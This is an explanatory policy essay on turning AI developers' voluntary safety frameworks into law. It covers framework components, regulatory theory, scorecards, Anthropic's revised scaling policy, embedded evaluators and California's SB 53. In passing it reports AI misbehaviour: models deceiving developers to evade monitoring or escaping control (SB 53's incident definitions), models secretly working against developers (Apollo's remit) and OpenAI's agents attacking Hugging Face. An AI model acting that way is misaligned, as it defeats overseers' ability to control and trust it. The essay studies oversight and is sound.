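# Should AI developers' voluntary safety plans become law, and which parts should be mandatory?

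## What a safety plan is and how a law can require one

A safety plan is an AI developer's written account of how it will assess, limit and respond to severe risks from its models. These risks are rare and large. A model might help someone build a biological weapon, attack the computers that run a power grid, or act in ways that its developer can no longer control. The plans come from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, and are also called safety frameworks or frontier AI frameworks, among other names. Companies began publishing them in September 2023 as voluntary promises, and METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compared twelve of them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Since 2025 California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have turned parts of these plans into legal duties. Whether other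 legislatures should do the same depends on what a plan contains and what a law would require, which can range from posting a document online to obeying a technical rule that the state wrote.

### The parts of a plan

Most plans start with risk identification, in which the developer works out how a model could contribute to a catastrophe. The Frontier Model Forum's *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a brief from an industry body, names two areas that every plan should cover: cyber attacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Many plans add the automation of AI research, and a few add manipulation or loss of control.

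For each risk, the developer then sets a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the plan requires stronger safeguards. In OpenAI's 2025 plan, for example, a model reaches the "High" biological threshold if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. These thresholds use ability as a proxy for risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that developers' plans typically lack the explicit figures for tolerable risk used in aviation and nuclear power.

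A threshold is the "if" half of an if-then rule. In a hypothetical rule, if the model can coach a beginner through making a dangerous virus, then the developer must add a filter that blocks such requests before releasing it. Much of the rest of a plan exists to make such rules work.

The developer finds out whether the "if" has come true by running model evaluations, which are tests of what the model can do. A half-hearted test can falsely reassure the developer, so seven of the twelve plans in METR's comparison include a commitment to test in a way that does not underestimate the model's abilities. Nine address when or how often to test. The "then" is a set of safeguards, such as filters, monitoring and limits on who may use the model, and all twelve plans include some. Eleven also cover the security of model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. Anyone who copies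 the weights can run the model without the company's filters.

A safety plan can commit the developer to holding a model back if a safeguard is not ready. The Frontier Model Forum, writing when only a handful of plans existed, said all of them included this commitment. METR later found that nine of twelve plans give conditions for halting release and eight give conditions for halting development.

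Governance provisions set out who in the company makes decisions and who, inside or outside it, checks them. Revision provisions set out how the plan can be changed. Developers revise their plans often. For example, METR's December 2025 comparison quotes version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, while METR's index, *Published company policies*, lists version 3.1. A law that requires a developer to follow "its plan" therefore lets the developer change its own obligations by rewriting the plan, unless the law also controls revisions.

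The last part is incident response, what the company does after a safeguard has failed. It has no separate heading in METR's nine common elements or the Forum's five components.

### Preventing an accident and responding to one

That gap reflects an old distinction in safety regulation between preventive planning, which tries to keep something from going wrong, and emergency planning, which sets out what people will do once it has. In the virus example, the threshold, the test and the filter all belong to prevention. Suppose the filter fails and an employee discovers on a Sunday night that a user has obtained the instructions. Someone needs the power to suspend the account or withdraw the model, and someone has to preserve the records and know which public authority to call. If a thief has copied the weights, the company needs a different response, because withdrawing the model does little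 about a copy running elsewhere.

Older rules treat preventing accidents and responding to them as separate tasks. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) describes a US Environmental Protection Agency rule that requires firms handling hazardous chemicals to analyse their hazards, establish a management plan to prevent releases, and create a plan for responding to emergencies. AI developers' plans combine these tasks and mostly cover prevention. Some measures serve both purposes, such as a halt, which is a precaution before a model is released and an emergency measure afterwards.

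A developer uses its preventive measures on every new model, so an outsider with access can check whether it ran the test and switched on the filter. An emergency plan goes unused until there is an emergency, so before then only a rehearsal gives much idea of whether it would work. Experience with emergency plans in hospitals and schools therefore applies mainly to incident response and less to thresholds or evaluations.

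### Seven ways for a state to act

A state that wants developers to have safety plans can choose among several legal forms. The table applies each to the invented virus rule, ordered roughly from least to most binding.

| Legal form | What it would mean for the virus rule | What the developer still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Encouragement | Officials recommend a test and a filter; ignoring them carries no penalty | Everything |
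| Disclosure duty | The developer must publish what it does about this risk, however little that is | The content and quality of its measures |
| Duty to follow one's own plan | If the developer has adopted the rule, releasing the model without the filter breaks the law | Whether to adopt the rule, how strict to make it, when to change it |
| Planning mandate with required headings | The plan must include a biological threshold, a test and a safeguard, and the developer must follow it | Where the threshold lies, which test and which safeguard |
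| Regulator's approval | The developer may not release the model until an agency has accepted its threshold, test and filter | What to propose |
| Performance standard | The released model may answer at most 1 in 1,000 dangerous requests on an official test | How to reach that figure |
| Prescriptive rule | The developer must run a specified kind of filter and retest it every six months | Very little |

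Real laws combine these forms. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, and it lists thresholds among the subjects the framework must address. One provision therefore contains a duty to disclose, a duty to follow one's own plan and a set of required headings. A developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear.

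A law can define the topics a plan must cover loosely or tightly. The European Union's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, requires signatories to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one above what the model has reached. SB 53 is less specific about this. Coglianese and Lazer see a trade-off. Inspectors can hardly tell whether a firm has complied with a law that requires only "appropriate" procedures, but a law that lists every step takes away firms' freedom to fit the plan to their own operations, which was the reason for letting them write it. Some regulators have kept the binding rule general and put the detail into non-binding guidance.

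Some other industries already require approval in advance. Canadian regulators approve fish processors' safety plans before they are used, while US regulators check them afterwards. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines a gradual route to advance approval for AI. Developers would first notify the government of large training runs, and later submit a structured case that a run is acceptably safe. They might eventually need permission, as rocket launch operators do.

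In 2025 xAI included a performance standard in its own safety plan, with a target of answering fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries on an internal biology and chemistry test. A legislature could require a similar target. But the test uses a fixed set of questions, so a model could meet the target and still answer restricted queries that are phrased differently.

The table orders rules by how much discretion the developer loses, not by how much safety the public gains. A planning mandate can be expensive even though it leaves the developer more discretion than a trivial prescriptive rule. The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, a chapter in a 2018 report by the US scientific advisory body, sorts rules by whether they command a means or an end, and by whether they address one part of the problem or the whole. A planning mandate commands a means and addresses the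 whole problem. The six-monthly filter check also commands a means, but for one part. The table leaves out the scheme's fourth type, which sets an end for the whole problem. Coglianese gives the workplace example "Keep workplace free from recognized hazards". An AI equivalent would be a general duty not to cause a catastrophe, but a court could often apply it only after the catastrophe.

### When it makes sense to let firms write the rules

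Coglianese and Lazer argue that whether a state should require firms to plan or tell them what to do depends on what the regulator can easily find out. A performance standard works if the regulator can measure the harm, or something closely tied to it. A prescriptive rule works if firms are similar and their technology changes little, so that the same measure suits all of them. A planning mandate, which scholars call management-based regulation, is the strongest candidate where firms differ, outcomes are hard to measure, and each firm understands its own hazards better than any official does.

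In food safety, for example, inspectors used to check carcasses by sight and smell, which does not reveal microbes. Laboratory tests do, but perishable food may have to ship before the results arrive. One US agency also oversaw plants that made products as different as raw ground beef and meat-topped pizza. So regulators required each processor to analyse its own hazards, find the points in production where it could control them, set limits at those points and keep records.

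*Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) applies the argument to AI. Much of its case rests on the variety of AI as a whole, from self-driving cars to hiring software, and that part transfers poorly to frontier developers, a small group of companies that build broadly similar products. But the condition about differences between firms also covers change over time, and that part fits well, because a filter that a legislature specifies this year may be useless against next year's models. The other two conditions also hold. Catastrophes are too rare to serve as a measure of safety, and a regulator that waited for one would already have failed. On the knowledge condition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites scarce public information as one reason outside assessments of developers' compliance remain limited.

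The small number of developers also weakens one objection to requiring approval in advance. Coglianese and Lazer regard approval as prohibitively costly when an agency has many sites to oversee and few resources. One US workplace rule on chemical hazards, for example, covered more than 25,000 facilities. An agency overseeing one or two dozen developers would have far fewer plans to review, though it would need staff who can judge them.

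### Why firms may plan badly

In the same theory, let *C* be the cost of planning and *M* the firm's net gain from carrying out the plan, which can be negative. Before it plans, the firm knows only the expected value, E(*M*). Without penalties, it will plan if E(*M*) is greater than *C*, and it will carry out the plan if *M* turns out to be positive. The state can add one penalty for not planning and another for planning without following through. To change the firm's behaviour, the expected penalty for not planning must exceed the shortfall *C* − E(*M*), and the expected penalty for not following through must exceed the loss from carrying out the plan.

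Firms sometimes see planning as a waste of money even though the measures it identifies would pay for themselves. In those cases, the law need only require the planning. Massachusetts took this approach when it required heavy users of toxic chemicals to study how to use less, without obliging them to act on the findings. In one survey, about 80% of the facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. A duty to plan is not enough when the measures cost a firm more than they bring in. Coglianese and Lazer think that, most often, firms lack sufficient reason either to plan or to carry out their plans.

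Enforcing only the plans that firms choose to write can have the perverse effect of discouraging them from planning, as the paper's figures illustrate. If a firm sees a 10% chance that planning will uncover a saving of $1 million, its expected gain, E(*M*), is $100,000, and it will plan if planning costs less than that. If there is also a 10% chance that planning will uncover a measure that benefits only the public, and that the regulator will force the firm to spend $2 million on it, E(*M*) falls to minus $100,000 and the firm will choose not to plan.

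For AI, this is a serious objection to a law that only requires developers to follow their own plans. Breaking a precise promise could bring a fine, so a developer has reason to write vaguely, set its thresholds high or drop the rule altogether. Required headings help somewhat because the developer has to address each subject, but it can still choose an undemanding threshold. Companies published plans before any law required them to, which suggests that some kind of planning benefits them, if only in reputation, but doesn't show that they would benefit from a safeguard that delays a lucrative release.

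Firms under a planning mandate may, in Coglianese and Lazer's words, "simply go through the motions or game the system". The result is a paper plan, which satisfies the requirement but would not work in practice. This problem is worst where planning mandates could help most, with hazards that the firm can see but inspectors miss. The state relies on the firm to identify these hazards, so the firm can most easily leave them out.

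The early record in food safety partly supports this. In 2000–01 the US Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 meat and poultry plants in depth and found significant violations in 44. In 42 of those plants, the reason was an incomplete hazard analysis. But the department also found Salmonella in fewer samples after the rule took effect, by roughly 10 to 60% depending on the product. These are before-and-after figures without a comparison group, so the rule may not have caused all of the decline. They suggest that a mandate can coincide with real improvement even when many of the plans are poor.

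Two decades later Coglianese and Crum repeat the warning about pro forma plans and conclude that AI rules will need audits by regulators or other outsiders. But an auditor whom the firm selects and pays has a motive to be lenient, so the regulator has to watch the auditor as well as the firm. Putting inspectors on site is not enough either. The Department of Agriculture had inspectors at every meat and poultry plant under its jurisdiction, but they could judge only whether staff followed the plan, not whether the plan was any good. Officials in its two largest inspection offices expected to need up to five more years to review all the plans in their districts.

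## Developers' voluntary safety plans, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first safety plan in September 2023 and called it a Responsible Scaling Policy. In a review of the policy's record, Anthropic (2026) said it had hoped that the plan would make its own staff treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model, that rivals would copy it, and that governments might eventually write something similar into law. OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon adopted similar plans. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count eleven companies that have followed Anthropic, for a total of twelve with a published plan.

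### Promises to governments

In July 2023, two months before Anthropic published its policy, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024. The signatories promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights and reward outsiders who reported flaws. They also promised to develop ways to mark AI-generated audio and images, report publicly on their models' abilities and limits, study risks to society, and work on problems such as climate change and cancer. The companies intended to keep these commitments until regulations on the same subjects took effect.

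At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, companies pledged to publish safety plans, in the form of frameworks for managing severe risks. The earlier White House commitments had not included such a plan. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI's December 2025 assessment, found that twelve companies had kept the pledge and six had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. DeepSeek and Alibaba had neither signed the pledge nor published a plan, and a voluntary system cannot compel any of these eight companies to publish one.

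### How well companies kept their word

Anyone can check whether a company has the plan it pledged in Seoul, but the White House commitments are much vaguer. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used the wording of those commitments to write 30 yes-or-no indicators, and scored all 16 signatories on them in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* For example, a company earned a point for having a programme to detect insider threats only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had one. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about three quarters, and the whole team settled the rest.

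The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

Companies scored highest on marking AI-generated audio and images, averaging 92%, but those that made no such models got the points automatically. The eight companies that did make them averaged 84%. Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, where 11 of the 16 got zero and none got full marks. (Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only 17% fits the individual scores.) Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also helps to market them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government. This is roughly what one would expect from Coglianese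 and Lazer's theory, since firms don't need to be compelled to do what already benefits them.

A zero on weight security means that the researchers found no public evidence of it, which does not prove that the company's security was poor. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, and describing defences in detail may help a thief. Some signatories did little or no model development and had few weights to protect. The scores also do not show how much the commitments changed companies' behaviour. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight 45%, although both groups had more than 15 months to comply. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' existing practices were closer to what they signed.

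SaferAI's researchers studied how much companies promise in the twelve published plans, not whether they keep those promises. They scored each plan from 0 to 100% on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process. Anthropic's plan scored highest, at 34%, followed by OpenAI's at 33%. Cohere's scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%.

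The researchers deliberately chose a demanding benchmark, so the low scores partly reflect how young the field is. The companies' own best work is a fairer standard. A plan combining the strongest provision on each criterion from any of the twelve plans would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, where the combined plan would score 75% and the median was 20%. Appointing a risk officer or setting up an internal audit requires no scientific breakthrough, yet seven of the twelve plans scored zero on internal audit.

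Other weaknesses are harder to fix. Almost no plan included a process for finding kinds of risk the company had not already listed. The median score for measures to show that a model will stay under its developer's control was 6%.

Companies also left themselves a lot of discretion. Many wrote "may consider" or "as appropriate" about steps as large as pausing development. When SaferAI's researchers scored how clearly each company commits to stopping if its safeguards fall short, no plan scored above 50%. xAI, for instance, wrote only that it "may" shut a system down temporarily. No company promised not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings.

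### What published documents can show

Both groups of researchers worked from public documents and did not examine any company's internal practices. They could tell when a promise was missing, vague or weaker than the year before. They could also identify a broken promise if the company had promised to publish something. For example, xAI had committed to sharing test results but released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document that normally reports them.

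Public documents reveal much less about whether staff ran a test properly before a launch or whether a filter works. SaferAI's researchers acknowledge that they may have underrated careful companies that write terse documents, and overrated companies that follow their detailed plans poorly. They add that outsiders cannot tell the two kinds of company apart without independent audits.

Rankings also depend on what the assessor counts. SaferAI's researchers scored Meta at 21% and Google DeepMind at 20%, while another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. SaferAI's researchers counted only explicit commitments in the plans, while other assessors also give credit for things like safety research. Legislators will not learn from either scorecard which company is safest. The scores are more useful for showing which promises companies avoid making when free to choose.

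### Anthropic withdraws its pledge to pause

Anthropic's plan originally contained the kind of promise that is hardest for a company to keep, one that could force it to give up a product launch. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy as saying that it "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind. Anthropic later described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

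Anthropic's main reason was competition. The old policy committed it to keeping the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever other developers did. The new version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the one that paused can no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

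The thresholds had also proved hard to apply. Anthropic's models eventually passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. The company switched on its stricter safeguards as a precaution, but it could not use such uncertain evidence to persuade rivals and governments to act, which had been one of the policy's original purposes.

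Anthropic expected to need some safeguards later that a single company could not put in place on its own. It cites a report in which RAND, a research institute, describes security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its future requirements loosely enough to meet them, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

Williams and Freund report one more reason. The old policy gave Anthropic a motive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because it might then have to adopt very costly safeguards or pause. This is the perverse incentive in Coglianese and Lazer's model, but at Anthropic it arose without a regulator.

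Critics of the change point out that other people had relied on the promise. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits Anthropic for announcing openly and in advance that it would not keep its earlier commitments. But thezvi argues that breaking them makes it harder to trust Anthropic in future, and harder for developers and governments to coordinate. In a second post, thezvi describes version 3.0 as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

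How much Anthropic gave up is debatable. The 2023 policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival on the verge of causing a global catastrophe. The 2024 version went further and let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund therefore think the pledge was always conditional, and they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. In their account, the company used to start from strong safeguards that it could lower if rivals' safeguards lagged, but now starts from weaker ones that it will strengthen if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

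They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Releasing such a model in breach of a public pledge would have drawn heavy scrutiny and perhaps the attention of regulators. They expect a much milder reaction if the company publishes a report admitting a high risk and then releases the model anyway.

Anthropic still makes a narrower promise to delay "highly capable" models, which it currently defines as those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will hold its own back until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and Anthropic's are worse. Anthropic itself judges whether these conditions hold, and it admits that it will often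 lack the information to be sure.

### What Anthropic added in exchange

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised to tell the public more. Every three to six months it will publish a Risk Report covering what its models can do, how they might cause harm, which safeguards are in use and how much risk remains. The reports also cover models that only Anthropic's staff use, if those pose significant extra risks. If the company's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models are just as dangerous, the report must be approved by both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company.

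Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it explicitly does not treat as hard commitments. In February 2026 it set a goal of finding ways around its own biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty programme, by January 2027. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it met this goal on 6 October 2026, after comparing an automated system with the results of bounties it had run since April. This is some evidence that a company can follow through on a non-binding public goal, although Anthropic both set the goal and judged whether it had been met. Its October roadmap includes a plan for a policy framework on the pace of AI development, due by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

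Anthropic's policy provides for only limited outside review. The company must commission an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out information that a reader would need to judge the risk. Anthropic's own executives, board or trust decide whether the omissions are that serious. In February 2026, none of its models met the conditions. About once a year, a third party will also check whether the company has followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether the policy is adequate.

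Williams and Freund complain that Anthropic is still "grading its own homework". They suggest promises it could easily have added, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals. They also fear that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their plans without offering anything in return. But on balance they came to accept the new version, because they would rather a company be honest about its constraints than retain a commitment it will not follow.

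Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026. The company's board must approve each change, and the company publishes the differences, but nobody outside the company can block a revision.

### Pauses without a legal duty

Companies held models back voluntarily in 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that it had suspended internal access to a model trained for long tasks. During limited use inside the company, the model had failed in new ways that OpenAI's existing tests had not caught. OpenAI used these failures to develop better tests. A voluntary system should work this way, with companies noticing problems, stopping and telling others. But outsiders learned of the episode only because OpenAI chose to describe it, and they cannot know how many similar episodes went unreported.

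Anthropic went further on 30 November 2026, when it announced that it was pausing the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In the essay announcing the pause, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), chief executive Dario Amodei also proposes principles for AI legislation and presents Anthropic's own actions as steps towards them.

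Nine months earlier, Anthropic had withdrawn its promise to pause. After that change, thezvi wrote that many observers expected the company to do nothing for safety that would much interfere with its business plans. The November pause is evidence against that prediction. It is also in tension with Anthropic's own argument that a developer who stops alone lets careless rivals take the lead. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares jumped on the news, but one day's trading is weak evidence of what several months without a new product would cost. A pause in general release is also narrower than the old pledge, which covered training, and Anthropic can end this voluntary pause at any time.

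### Outside evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside researchers working inside a company with access much like an employee's. The promises came after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Both companies also accepted outside assessment in a voluntary accord at the White House that month. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI spoke of "editorial independence".

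This would be a change from earlier practice. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model in June, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published.

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks, who said that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before decide for themselves what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said that it did not want approval over whole reports and only redacts confidential information. The details a company most wants to keep secret can be the same ones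 that a reader needs to judge a model's risk.

Anthropic's financial ties to its first embedded evaluator are another problem. The evaluator, Faculty, is a specialist AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators had argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial dealings with the developer they assess.

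On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Length and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports, from which OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information |
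| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training by trial and error | One run only; the two sides have yet to agree the scope of a second assessment |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests for misbehaviour | Six weeks; no public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings made public |

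ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering the assessors source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, among other things. That is much more than an outsider normally sees, but less than the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, promised in September. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages, and that Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee not on an approved list. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

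OpenAI answers that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. Three safety researchers it had recently fired are less hopeful. One of them, Tomek Korbak, who had been the company's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly.

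Better access would not solve every problem, because the tests themselves are still weak. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI, told NPR for *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that test results are very difficult to generalize beyond the situations tested. It is easier to check whether a company has kept its promises, given access to its records and staff. Yet thezvi points out that none of OpenAI's four assessors is responsible for checking whether the company follows its own safety commitments.

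## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's Senate Bill 53 made it unlawful for the largest developers to break their own safety plans. It became law on 29 September 2025 as the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. In the bill's findings, legislators wrote that major developers had already established publishing such plans as an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. The legislature made this practice a legal minimum and left most safety decisions to the companies.

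### Who has to comply

The statute, reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines two tiers of developer. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. That total includes later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

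Only large developers have to write a safety plan. A start-up with $400 million in revenue could train the most capable model in the world without publishing a plan, though it would still have to report serious incidents and post a short fact sheet about the model. The legislators acknowledged in their findings that smaller companies might pose catastrophic risks in future and that the state might then need another law.

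The act applies only to catastrophic risks, which it defines as foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyber attack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes falls in share prices, lawful federal activity, and harm from information that is already public in much the same form.

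### What the plan must cover

A large developer's plan must describe how the company approaches ten subjects. Most match the parts of the voluntary plans: capability thresholds, safeguards, security of model weights, internal governance and revisions. The developer must also explain how it draws on recognised standards, how it uses outside assessors, and how it reviews its safeguards before it releases a model or uses one extensively inside the company. The plan must also cover two subjects that voluntary plans often treat lightly: how the company will identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and how it will manage the risks of internal deployment, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

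The act does not set a standard for any of the ten. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis given to legislators shortly before the bill passed, describes a duty to explain "whether and how" developers assess and manage catastrophic risks. A developer may choose undemanding thresholds and safeguards, but it must then follow its published plan.

SB 53 also lets a developer rewrite its plan. The developer must review the plan at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days of making it. It does not need anyone's approval, and the publication clause does not require it to publish the new version before acting on it. If the plan contained a pledge to pause, like the one Anthropic withdrew in February 2026, the developer could remove the pledge by publishing the revised plan and its reasons.

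Under two other clauses, no frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, and a large developer may not mislead the public about whether it follows its plan. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. Developers may redact trade secrets, security details and some other sensitive material from the documents they publish, but they must explain the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the full text for five years.

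### What developers must report about each model

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. For smaller developers, the report is a basic fact sheet that includes the release date, supported languages, intended uses and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A model card can serve as the report. xAI broke only a voluntary promise when it released Grok 4 without a model card in 2025, but the same release would probably break the law now.

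These reports cover models that a developer makes available to other people. Many risks arise earlier, while staff are training and testing a model. A large developer must send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. It must do this every three months unless it specifies another reasonable schedule. The agency must restrict access to these summaries, and the act exempts them from California's public records law, so outsiders cannot compare them with the published plan.

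### Incidents and deadlines

Developers must report a critical safety incident to the same agency within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
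- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The first three definitions require actual harm, so the theft of a frontier model's weights does not meet the first if nobody has yet been hurt. Yet a warning would be most useful at that point, because the authorities might still find the thief before anyone uses the model. The 15-day deadline also runs from when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer that monitors its models badly may report later than a careful one and still meet the deadline.

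From January 2027, the agency must publish an annual summary of incidents that does not identify the companies. It may also accept a federal reporting scheme in place of the state's if the federal one is at least roughly as strict. A developer that opts into the federal scheme and fails to meet its requirements breaks California law.

### Whistleblowers and penalties

The new whistleblower protection covers employees whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not prevent them from telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the act, and may not punish them for doing so. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence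 that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates on any investigation. The company must share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter, excluding anyone accused in a report. California's general whistleblower law still covers other staff, but it protects reports of legal violations, so an engineer outside the safety teams who reports a reckless but lawful decision has less protection than a colleague whose job is to assess risks.

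Penalties depend on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for them. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so smaller frontier developers must report incidents and publish fact sheets but face no penalty under the act itself if they fail to.

Under SB 53, a large developer can owe a penalty before anyone is hurt if it breaks its plan, files a late report or misleads the public. This makes the law useful for prevention in a way that liability for accidents is not, but its usefulness depends on whether the attorney general can find out about the breach.

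### What California left out

SB 53 replaced SB 1047, a much stronger bill also by Senator Scott Wiener, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have let the state help decide what counted as safe enough. The table compares the act with what SB 1047 would have required, as described in the committee's analysis.

| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (enacted) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Safety protocols, cybersecurity and the ability to shut the model down completely | No separate duty before training; the developer's plan describes its own approach |
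| Release | A ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk | No ban; a report at or before release |
| Outside audit | An auditor to check compliance with the law | None; the plan describes how the developer uses outside assessors |
| State body | A Board of Frontier Models with power to issue guidance and some regulations | The Department of Technology may only recommend new definitions to the legislature |
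| Unredacted records | Available to the attorney general on request | The developer keeps them for five years |
| Penalties | Up to 10% of the cost of the computing used for training, then 30% for repeat offences | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Court orders | The attorney general could seek orders and damages | The act's own enforcement clause provides only for penalties |

For a model with $100 million in computing costs, a first offence under SB 1047 could have brought a $10 million penalty. But the bill reserved those penalties for developers whose models caused harm or posed an imminent risk to public safety. SB 53's fines are much lower but apply to more kinds of failure.

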